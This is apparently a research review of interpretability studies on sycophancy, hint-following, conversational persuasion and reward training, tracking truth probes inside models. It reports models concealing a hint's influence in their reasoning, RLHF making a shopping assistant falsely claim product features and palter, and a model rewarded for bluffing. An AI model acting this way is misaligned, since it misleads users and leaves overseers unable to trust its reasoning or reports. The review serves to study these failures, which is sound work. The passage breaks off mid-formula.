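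Before any reasoning, the probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. At the end of the reasoning, it did much better than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma and somewhat better for Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether the early probe could pick out the motivated cases from all the others, including those where the model would resist the hint. On this harder task, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, benchmarks and hint types.

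The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A stronger model might find more in the same text. It's also unclear what the early probe detects. It could separate motivated from aligned cases by detecting that the hint conflicts with the answer the probed model already favours, or that the probed model finds the question hard. Either could be true before that model has chosen its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the behaviour.

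They also trained probes to recover which option the hint named. For Qwen on MMLU questions with the expert hint, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 by the end. They suggest the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Attention heads can copy the hint from the prompt at any time, so the dip doesn't mean the network had lost it.

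The rise at the end could partly reflect the model preparing to write the hinted letter. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a case where a probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and reached 0.857 one token before. But such preparation can't fully explain the hint probe's results, because the probe was also accurate at the end of responses that did not follow the hint.

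### Tracking the lean sentence by sentence

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, measured how the preference changes during reasoning. They tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions. The user described a personal worry or loss before asking each question, then suggested a wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without this pressure.

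After each sentence of the reasoning, they appended "the answer is" with each option in turn and computed

lean = log [ P(correct answer) / P(user's answer) ]

A positive value favours the correct answer, a negative value favours the user's, and 0 means they are equally probable. In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village. The user then asks which events are most common along the boundaries of tectonic plates, and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes. The last column below adds up the changes that Duszenko and colleagues report:

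| Sentence | Content | Change | Lean afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hurricanes and tornadoes have more to do with weather | +1.9 | +4.5 |
| 4 | Sedimentation may not be closely linked to plate boundaries | +0.9 | +5.4 |
| 5 | Given the destroyed village, tidal waves seem the likely answer | −7.8 | −2.4 |
| 6 | Earthquakes and volcanoes are definitely related | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| 7 | Underwater earthquakes can trigger tsunamis | −0.6 | −0.6 |

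With natural logarithms, the correct answer is about 220 times as probable as the user's after sentence 4, and the user's answer is 11 times as probable as the correct one after sentence 5. Duszenko and colleagues say that sentence 5 commits the model to the wrong answer, but by their measure the two answers are equally probable again after sentence 6.

To test which sentences matter, they had the model complete the reasoning 20 times from just before a sentence and 20 times from just after it. If 16 of the first 20 completions reach the correct answer and only 4 of the second 20 do, the sentence lowered accuracy by 0.6. They call any sentence that lowers it by at least 0.5 a *sycophantic anchor*. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 87% of the 101 sycophantic responses contained such a sentence, compared with 13% of the 408 correct ones.

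The total count is hard to reconcile with this definition. Those percentages amount to about 140 responses, but the researchers report 1,462 sycophantic anchors, or roughly ten per response. Responses averaged about 20 sentences, so accuracy would have to drop sharply and recover repeatedly within a single response. Some of the labels may therefore be less reliable than the strict threshold suggests.

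Duszenko and colleagues also predicted the lean from the activations at the end of each sentence. A small neural network explained 74% of the variance in the Llama model and 48% in the smallest model. Linear regression explained 14% to 46%, so in most of the models a linear probe would miss much of this information.

They then trained linear probes at the end of the prompt and at each of the 30 tokens leading up to the end of the anchor, to see when sycophancy becomes detectable:

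| Model | Accuracy at the end of the prompt | Accuracy at the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% |

Accuracy (chance is 50%) rose fastest over the last few tokens, and Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. However, anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the Llama model's reasoning, so much of the build-up must happen within the first few sentences.

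Part of the rise may also come from the words the model has just written. The word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. A classifier using only word frequencies matched the activation probe in Qwen 7B and beat it by 8.7 points in Falcon. In the Llama model, the probe beat the classifier by 15.2 points, which is better evidence of an internal change that the text doesn't show.

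### Reasoning reduces sycophancy but can hide it

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning in six older models. The prompt suggested a wrong answer, either as the user's own view or as that of a Stanford professor. These are the shares of originally correct answers that each model gave up for the suggested one, first when it answered directly and then when it reasoned:

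| Model | User's opinion | Professor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% to 25% | 51% to 18% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38% to 8% | 84% to 21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% to 14% | 50% to 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% to 24% | 77% to 44% |
| o3-mini | 5% to 1% | 22% to 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% to 17% | 16% to 25% |

Reasoning increased sycophancy in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reduced it in every other model. When Llama reasoned, it moved to a third option, neither its original answer nor the suggested one, in 31% to 37% of cases, up from about 4% when it answered directly. Feng and colleagues interpret these shifts as independent reasoning, but some of the reduction in sycophancy may not be a gain in accuracy, because a model that drops a correct answer for a third option is still wrong.

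To follow the preference inside the three open models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), they used a *tuned lens*. The ordinary logit lens can misread early layers, which may encode information differently from the last one. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix W and a vector b, and trains them so that the layer's readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible:

probabilities = softmax(U(Wh + b))

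Here h is the layer's activation vector, U converts it to logits, and softmax converts those to probabilities, as in the model's final steps. Feng and colleagues cut each chain of thought at ten points, added "Therefore, the best answer is (" and subtracted the suggested answer's logit from the original answer's logit. The log ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so this difference is nearly the same as the lean in the tectonic-plates example.

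When the prompt suggested an answer, the last layer already favoured that answer before the model had written anything. Telling the model to think step by step weakened this preference even before the reasoning began. During the reasoning, the preference grew steadily in responses that were sycophantic with or without reasoning, and steadily reversed in those that reasoning corrected.

Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning. But they grouped the responses by final answer, which produces part of the pattern by itself, because responses selected for ending on the suggested answer have to move toward it at some point. Random walks sorted by where they finished would also show clear average trends.

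The written reasoning often gave little sign of these shifts. Its length, vocabulary and sentence structure were much the same with and without a suggestion. When reasoning moved a model back to its original answer, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. When a model adopted the suggested answer to a factual question, the most common flaw was that its reasoning supported another answer, or none, before it switched to the suggested one. A careful reader could notice this inconsistency. On questions without a correct answer, models mostly gave one-sided arguments, which are harder to recognise as a response to the user.

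### Is the answer settled before the reasoning starts?

Mirtaheri and Belkin can often predict from the prompt whether a hint will work, while Duszenko and colleagues reject the idea that the prompt determines the outcome. Their figures are closer than their conclusions. One study reports AUROC and the other balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. If the probe's scores for both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the two measures are related by

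AUROC = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracies of 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt then correspond to AUROCs of about 0.57 to 0.75, which overlap with Mirtaheri and Belkin's 0.65 to 0.82.

A probe can also perform this well when the model hasn't yet settled on an answer. Suppose a model gives in 80% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half. A probe that only detects which half a question belongs to has an AUROC of 0.80, even though the outcome of each attempt is still undecided when the reasoning begins.

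Differences between the probes probably explain some of the remaining gap. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that their non-linear probe outperformed linear probes by the most before the reasoning, which is where Duszenko and colleagues used linear probes. The hints also differ. The consistency hint, which changed answers most often, prompts the model to defend an answer it has supposedly given. A story about a tsunami isn't directly linked to an option until the model connects them in its reasoning.

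In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of two large models from their activations early in the reasoning on easy MMLU questions, but found signs of real deliberation on difficult science questions. Task difficulty is unlikely to explain the disagreement about hints, though, because Mirtaheri and Belkin's benchmarks include the science exam that Duszenko and colleagues used.

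Some evidence for early commitment is causal. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means probe can predict a model's final answer before the reasoning begins, and that steering activations along the probe's direction changes the answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) reports the same for decisions about whether to call a tool. Steering reversed 7% to 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. The wide range suggests that the early state matters much more in some settings than in others.

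*Thought Branches* (2025) shows that the written reasoning also has its own effect on the answer. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint it never mentioned, and copied it sentence by sentence into a prompt without the hint. Across 40 problems, the more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any single sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, was also 30% less frequent in hinted reasoning. The hint therefore seems to influence many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check, and the resulting text can lead the model to the wrong answer even after the hint is removed.

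## Conversations that reverse what is represented as factual

A hint can lead a model to a wrong answer within a single reply, and its influence can grow over several turns because the model reads its own earlier replies as part of each new prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked truth probes across whole conversations. Their probe could come to score wrong answers about the conversation's topic as factual and correct ones as non-factual, while its scores for unrelated facts remained accurate.

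### Scoring both answers to a question

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one to make the opposite answer correct, then filtered the results by hand. "Yes" is therefore correct as often as "No". Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have the same answer in any conversation. Context-relevant questions concern the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) for a conversation about machine consciousness.

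Gemma didn't have to choose an answer. The researchers wrote "Yes" after the question as if Gemma had replied, saved the residual stream at that token, and did the same with "No". They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the other 10% for testing. To summarise a set of questions, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

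Here φ is the probe's raw score for an answer, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and the sum runs over all the questions. In this invented example with two questions, the factual answer's score comes first in each cell:

| Point in the conversation | "Do you experience qualia?" (No / Yes) | "Do you lack feelings?" (Yes / No) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 / −2 | 1 / −2 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
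| Middle | −1 / 0 | 2 / −2 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| End | −4 / −1 | −3 / −2 | −3 − 1 = −4 |

In the middle row the margin is still positive, although the probe already ranks the answers about qualia in the wrong order. In the last row all four scores are negative. Shifting every score equally doesn't change the margin, because the margin compares the two answers to the same question. This matters for the real data because the scores of all answers drifted somewhat toward "non-factual" in the conversation about consciousness.

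### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues began with a simple prompt in which the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the two examples that follow, the model says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

A probe trained on questions with no preceding conversation separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly at the start. It did much worse after the instruction, and after the examples it ranked non-factual answers above factual ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did both probes in Qwen3 14B. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

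Gemma was following an instruction, so the reversal is poor evidence that it had come to represent the Earth as larger than the sun. The probe had probably learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true, the same ambiguity as in Jayabahu's game. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions, with their true labels, to the training set, much as Jayabahu had added rival trials.

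### Consciousness and chakras

They then tested this more robust probe on two scripted conversations, inserted into the prompt as though Gemma had taken part. One was an excerpt from a published conversation about a model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in Indian religious traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

In both cases the margin stayed positive for generic questions and turned negative for questions about the topic. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's own answers, which is a measure of behaviour and not a probe score:

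| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The probe's scores changed along with Gemma's answers, so this is not override. In an override, the probe would have kept scoring the factual answers higher while Gemma gave the others. Gemma got 0% of the questions right, whereas a model that said yes to everything would have got half right, because the questions are balanced. Gemma must therefore have processed what each question asked and given the answer that a believer in chakras would give.

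The effect also spread slightly beyond the topic. Gemma had called itself a god in the chakra conversation, and afterwards it answered fewer questions about its own identity correctly.

The "factual" answer to the question about qualia is "No", which not everyone accepts as settled, so the chakra conversation is the cleaner test. The researchers chose the probe's layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions after these same conversations, so the stability of generic facts at that layer is partly a result of that choice. However, the reversal on the topic questions appeared at nearly every layer from about layer 24 onward, the point at which the probe first became reliable. A probe trained without the opposite-day examples gave similar results.

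### What strengthens or weakens the reversal

The reversal doesn't depend on who wrote the replies. The probe scores changed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as possible.

The researchers also had a large model write a debate between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. As Gemma took each side in turn, the margin swung back and forth. They also added a turn to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user says that the model is being evaluated and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions then moved back toward the correct answers but stayed negative. The margin for generic facts unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

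Openly fictional text had much less effect. The probe's scores barely changed when the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun at the user's request. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, that becomes conscious changed the scores somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little. This could be an effect of size itself, or the smallest model may have made less use of a long conversation. The researchers couldn't repeat the main experiment on Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even with no conversation before them.

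Contrast-consistent search, another way of finding truth directions, fared worse. It uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent verdicts on yes/no questions. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified generic facts well with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on generic facts.

Finally, they tested steering by finding a direction at the token before the answer that distinguished questions whose correct answer is "Yes" from those whose correct answer is "No", and pushing the activations along it. With no conversation, this made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No" to the chakra questions. The effect on consciousness questions was similar with and without the conversation, so a developer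 who tests a steering method in one long conversation can't assume that it will work in the next. This experiment doesn't show that the probe's direction affects behaviour, because that direction comes from a later token.

### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play interpretation, in which the model reorganises its representations to fit the character it is playing, over a change in something like belief. The debate is their best evidence, because an actor reading both parts would switch sides with each turn, but it would be strange for a speaker's beliefs to do so. The weak effect of stories also fits, since a model telling a story about a conscious machine is not speaking as that machine.

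Related evidence comes from work on the assistant axis, the direction that measures how far a model is operating as its default assistant. Lu and colleagues found that models were especially prone to drift from the assistant persona when users pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B eventually endorsed a user's delusions about AI sentience. When the researchers limited how far its activations could move along the axis and reran the conversation, Qwen hedged its claims and steered the user toward healthier behaviour.

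But a role alone doesn't reliably reverse a truth probe's scores. Sturgeon and colleagues found that when Llama fully adopted historical personas, a probe still scored most of the personas' errors as false. The Gemma conversations may have had more effect because they contained repeated claims about the topic, which a short character description doesn't. On that account, the model treats the claims as testimony. This would also explain the story result, since a reader who weighs sources would discount a claim in a science-fiction story. The debate is harder to explain this way because both sides' arguments are in the prompt by the later turns, although a model that gave most weight to the latest speaker would also swing back and forth.

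The probe may no longer measure truth in these conversations. It still sorts generic facts correctly, which suggests that the representation has shifted, but on those questions the factual answer is also the one Gemma would give. On the chakra questions the two answers differ, and the probe favors Gemma's. Training on opposite day rules out a probe that responds to one particular instruction. It doesn't rule out a probe that tracks which answer fits what the model has said so far, because the opposite-day prompt contains no earlier discussion of the test questions.

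One could test this by adding to the chakra conversation an unfamiliar reason to answer falsely, such as a user who pays for wrong answers. If the probe tracks what the model represents as true at that point, the payment should change Gemma's replies but not the probe's ranking.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises another difficulty, using the example of a guessing game in which a model answers questions about a secret concept and later readouts of the secret drift. It argues that such a readout establishes only what the model favours at that moment, and that further input can produce a different internal state without any change in an earlier belief. Lampinen and colleagues similarly concede that asking the question may itself alter the representation, perhaps by changing the model's role.

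### Persuasion measured from the outside

Arguing openly for a position in conversation can also change what a model says. Most research on this is behavioural. It records answers and actions, so it can't show whether the model's internal representations changed or only its output.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on an issue, gave them a task that filled the prompt with text, and asked again. In debates, two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas or of whether to fulfil a risky request. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure and answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also measured actions. They gave the models a task and a set of tools, where each choice implied a position, and had another model judge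 which position the choice reflected. These are the shares of positions that changed:

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: acted on | Reading: stated | Reading: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

The debate and reading columns use different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that debate is more powerful. GPT-5 changed its stated position 72.7% of the time when another model tried to persuade it by supplying relevant facts. In persuasion, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

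The changes in the models' actions are evidence that they weren't merely being polite to a debating partner. But the whole debate was still in the prompt when the models chose their tools, so they may have been staying consistent with their own recent statements. Most of these questions also have no agreed answer, so a truth probe couldn't show which position was correct.

The reading task suggests that models pick up more than specific arguments. For a selected set of texts and topics, Geng and colleagues deleted up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to a survey topic. After reading conservative texts with these sentences removed, Grok 4 still changed its answers 83% to 90% of the time. They attribute the shift to the broader framing of the text. Similarity in meaning is a rough filter, though, because an argument can bear on gun control without resembling a sentence about it.

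Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, studied questions that do have correct answers. Their test, DuET-PD, gives a model three turns of misleading arguments if its first answer was right and three turns of helpful ones if it was wrong. After each turn they ask the question again, without recording that exchange in the conversation. These are results for older models on MMLU-Pro:

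| Model | Correct at first | Correct after misleading turns | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected after helpful turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 27.3% | 51.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1% | 12.4% | 71.3% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 1.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |

The second column gives percentages of all questions, including those the model got wrong from the start. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as keeping its correct position in only 27.3% of cases, but it initially answered 55.9% of the questions correctly, so it kept about 49% of its correct answers.

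Every message opened by stating which answer was supposedly correct, and in one condition the persuader added nothing else. This repetition changed 76.0% of correct answers in the seven open models, across this benchmark and one on safety. Messages that added a logical argument changed 73.4%. In the two OpenAI models, repetition changed 32.2% and evidence-based arguments changed 40.9%. The open models, which are smaller, therefore seem to have responded mainly to the named answer, much as Llama's attention heads pass on whichever option a user mentions.

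Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated these factors more carefully by varying whether the user asked again, agreed or objected, and whether the message contained an answer. On short-answer questions, supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Tran then took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked a second time. Asking yet again fixed two of them and starting a fresh chat fixed none, while stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%.

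A fresh chat helps to separate errors caused by persuasion from errors that come from the model's weights. A chat model's weights don't change during a conversation, so an error caused by persuasion lasts only while the persuasive text, or the model's replies to it, remains in the prompt. Errors that persist in a fresh chat come from the weights. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) counts GPT-4o mini as having changed its belief if it gives the new answer when asked the original question again without the persuasion context. But with none of the conversation left in the prompt, a different answer could reflect only chance or the wording of the question.

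*Believed but Not Said* (2026) looks for differences between what models say in group discussions and what they say in private. The researchers show an agent the last five rounds of discussion and question it privately, without adding its reply to the chat. Depending on the version, they ask either for the answer the agent itself believes or for the group's conclusion. This can reveal such differences, but a private answer is still an output and may depend on who seems to be asking.

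### Probes on persuaded models

Some studies use probes to examine persuasion but don't measure representations of truth. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B read transcripts of one party trying to persuade another. Probes on its activations could identify roughly where in a dialogue persuasion succeeded. However, the model only read the dialogues, and nobody tried to change its own answers.

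Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, probed models under pressure from users who doubted climate science. Probes for the user's scepticism separated neutral from sceptical prompts perfectly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but only 72% of the time in Mistral-7B. In single replies, none of the models shifted toward false balance, and Llama asserted the scientific consensus more often. Cheon suggests that Mistral held its position because it barely detected the doubt. Replacing a layer's activations with those from neutral prompts gave no statistically reliable evidence that the layer caused Llama's response.

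Over five turns of growing scepticism, Llama's average assertiveness barely changed (2.63 to 2.54), but it became less firm about established facts (−0.38) and firmer in correcting myths (+0.50). Since the probes detect scepticism, they can't show whether Llama's representation of the facts also weakened.

*How Context Shapes Truth* measures truth more directly. For each statement, the researchers subtracted the activation that leads to a false reply from the one that leads to a true reply, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and computed the angle between the two difference vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned around layer 15. In some models, the angle grew again in later layers. Passages that contradicted what the model knew consistently produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

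These angles affect any frozen probe. If a probe points along the old difference vector, the gap between its scores for the true and false replies is proportional to

|v| cos θ

where |v| is the length of the new difference vector. At 60° the gap is half what it would be without the rotation, at 90° it vanishes, and beyond 90° it reverses. A contradicting passage can therefore weaken a probe without removing the distinction between true and false, but a reversal like the one in Gemma requires a turn of more than 90°.

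Tran trained a probe on the first answer in each conversation and applied it unchanged to later turns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer, and fell when a user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran concludes that the probe tracks answer persistence rather than truth.

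The evidence for this is mixed. Two of the three changes are what a truth probe should show, and persistence doesn't explain why the score rises when the model switches answers. A general rise in scores at the second turn, combined with a real truth signal, could produce all three. Tran's comparison with a probe trained on shuffled labels makes a simple drift less likely. But on new questions, the pattern held in Qwen2.5-7B, had some support in Llama-3-8B, and did not hold in four other models.

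Another of Tran's measures is weak evidence of override. When a user persuaded Qwen to abandon a correct answer, the probability that Qwen assigned to its own answer being true fell by 0.85 on average, so it was giving an answer that it would itself judge false. This result is behavioural, and if Qwen judged its answer without the persuasive message in the prompt, the result shows only that the weights still hold the fact.

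The most detailed account of what happens inside a persuaded model comes from Sun and colleagues, who used single passages and examined the attention head in Llama-3 that persuasive passages redirect. The head's output falls into four clusters, one for each answer option, arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the correct option's corner to the corner of the option the passage promotes.

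Heads in earlier layers set up the jump by reading keywords in the passage, such as the name of the promoted answer, and changing a single feature on the option tokens that determines which one the later head attends to. Replacing activations in these layers with ones from a version of the passage that hid the keywords made the correct answer more probable again. The same steps appeared in Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3.

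Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction that reads two features from the redirected heads' input and adjusts those heads' attention. On new questions, it raised the four models' accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved at least 95% of their correct answers to prompts without persuasion. Reversing the correction lowered their accuracy under persuasion by 31 to 42 points.

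So the network still held information that could restore many of the correct answers. This fits biased retrieval, and it is stronger evidence than a probe alone because changing how the network used the information changed its answers. It doesn't show whether the network marked the correct option as true. A correction that learned to steer attention away from the promoted option would also help, since the head would usually return to the option it preferred before. The experiments used one persuasive passage and four fixed options, and nobody has shown that the same heads produce the effect of a long conversation like the one about chakras.

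## What reward training changes in claims and beliefs

Unlike persuasion within a chat, reward training changes the weights, so any error it causes follows the model into every new conversation. Suppose a shop trains its assistant on customers' ratings, and afterwards the assistant tells people that a television has an OLED screen when the data sheet lists an ordinary LED one. The training could have changed any of three things:

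- *Knowledge*: the network no longer registers what the data sheet lists, or represents the OLED claim as true.
- *Arrangement*: the network still separates true claims from false ones, but along a different direction.
- *Claims*: the network represents the OLED claim as false, as it did before, and the assistant makes the claim anyway.

A truth probe frozen before the training and one refitted afterwards can help to tell these apart. If both are sound, they should score the OLED claim like this:

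| What training changed | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | The assistant's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | wrong | wrong | false |
| Arrangement | wrong | right | true or false |
| Claims | right | right | false |

Training can also change several of these at once. Jayabahu notes that truth-related probes can degrade after ordinary reward training that never targeted them, which may be a change of arrangement. Truth probes also transfer less well to sycophantic answers in chat models than in their base versions, which may be the same kind of change. Other results look more like changes in what models claim. Several of Jayabahu's reward-trained models gave rivals false answers while the true bit stayed readable, and the refreshed Llama agreed with fewer wrong claims while most of its shared heads stayed the same.

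### A shopping assistant trained for satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training for immediate user satisfaction changes what an assistant claims. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth to contradict it.

In their test, a customer chooses among three products and can see only the prices. The assistant can also see a table of features, and the customer asks for one of them, such as an OLED screen. The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions, in which the table lists the feature as present, lists it as absent or leaves it out. The customer would be most pleased to hear that the cheapest product has the feature, so the assistant has an incentive to say it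 does even when the feature is missing. Another language model then judged what the assistant claimed.

These are the results for Llama-3-8B before and after training with human-feedback methods (RLHF):

| Feature in the table | Assistant claims it is present | Assistant is uncertain | Assistant claims it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% to 97.8% | 8.8% to 1.0% | 3.7% to 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% to 84.5% | 62.3% to 9.7% | 16.8% to 5.8% |
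| Absent | 11.8% to 67.9% | 26.3% to 6.3% | 61.9% to 25.8% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplified deception more when the truth was unknown, but the difference is modest. Training multiplied the odds of falsely claiming that a feature was present by about 21 when its presence was unknown and by about 16 when it was absent.

Cramér's V between the claims and the facts fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means one determines the other. The claims had become much less informative, but they still depended on the facts. The trained assistant claimed a feature 97.8% of the time when the product had it and 67.9% of the time when it didn't.

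One printed example shows some of this remaining sensitivity. A customer wanted an OLED television, but two of the sets had no panel type listed and the third was LED. Before training, Llama-2-7B said so. After training, it still warned that the LED set might not match, but it promoted the two sets with no listed panel type by saying they could offer deeper blacks and wider viewing angles.

### An index of indifference to truth

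To compare what a model claims with what it believes, Liang and colleagues defined a *Bullshit Index*:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true (a probability p from 0 to 1) and its explicit claim (1 for "true", 0 for "false"). For a variable with only two values, the correlation is

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

where μ₁ is the average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

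As an invented example, take four statements that a model believes with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so that σ is 0.354. The index depends on which of them it claims are true:

| Kind of speaker | Claims, in the same order | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | true, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lies every time | false, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Claims unrelated to belief | true, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |
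| Claims anything it believes at 0.15 or more | true, true, true, false | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Always says "true" | true, true, true, true | undefined | undefined |

In the fourth row, μ₁ is 0.633, μ₀ is 0.1 and q is 0.75, so r = (0.633 − 0.1) / 0.354 × 0.433 = 0.65.

The honest speaker and the liar both score near 0 because their claims depend closely on their beliefs, and only the sign of r distinguishes them. The last row shows a gap in the formula. A speaker who calls everything true ignores the truth, but the index is undefined because there are no "false" claims from which to compute μ₀.

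After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). A rise of this size need not mean that claims depend less on belief. The speaker in the fourth row always bases its claims on its belief, but its low threshold for saying "true" puts its index 0.34 above the honest speaker's. Liang and colleagues' results fit a lowered threshold fairly well, since explicit claims became more frequent, especially where the model's belief was low.

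Liang and colleagues measured the model's "belief" by asking it about the feature as a multiple-choice question and taking the probability of the first token of its reply as p. That probability is an output of the last layer, not an activation from an earlier one, so a gap between p and the sales claim shows that the model answers differently in two formats. They conclude that training left the model less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. The multiple-choice answers support this, because a model that had lost the ability to read the table would have failed those questions too. They don't show what the network represented while it was writing the sales reply.

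A truth probe would also miss some misleading replies because each sentence in them is true. Liang and colleagues call this *paltering*, as when an adviser praises a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. Paltering became more common and more harmful after RLHF. With the other kinds of misleading language held constant, it lowered the customer's outcome by 0.49 on the researchers' utility scale before training and by 0.89 after it. These labels are less reliable than the feature claims because people barely agreed on them. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

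### A frozen probe on a model that learned to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) looked for the truth in the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on small logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows. If p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2, and p4 follows from p3, then p4 is derivable. If the last rule instead requires p6, which is neither given nor derivable, then p4 is underivable.

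The model can answer "derivable" and give a proof, or "underivable" and list everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or the list. The researchers deliberately also paid a smaller reward, b, for "derivable" without a valid proof. On an underivable puzzle this answer is a bluff, and it always pays. The honest answer pays r, but only if the list is correct, which at the start was the case with probability p = 0.77. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each puzzle and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average, so on these puzzles it favours honesty when

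p × r > b

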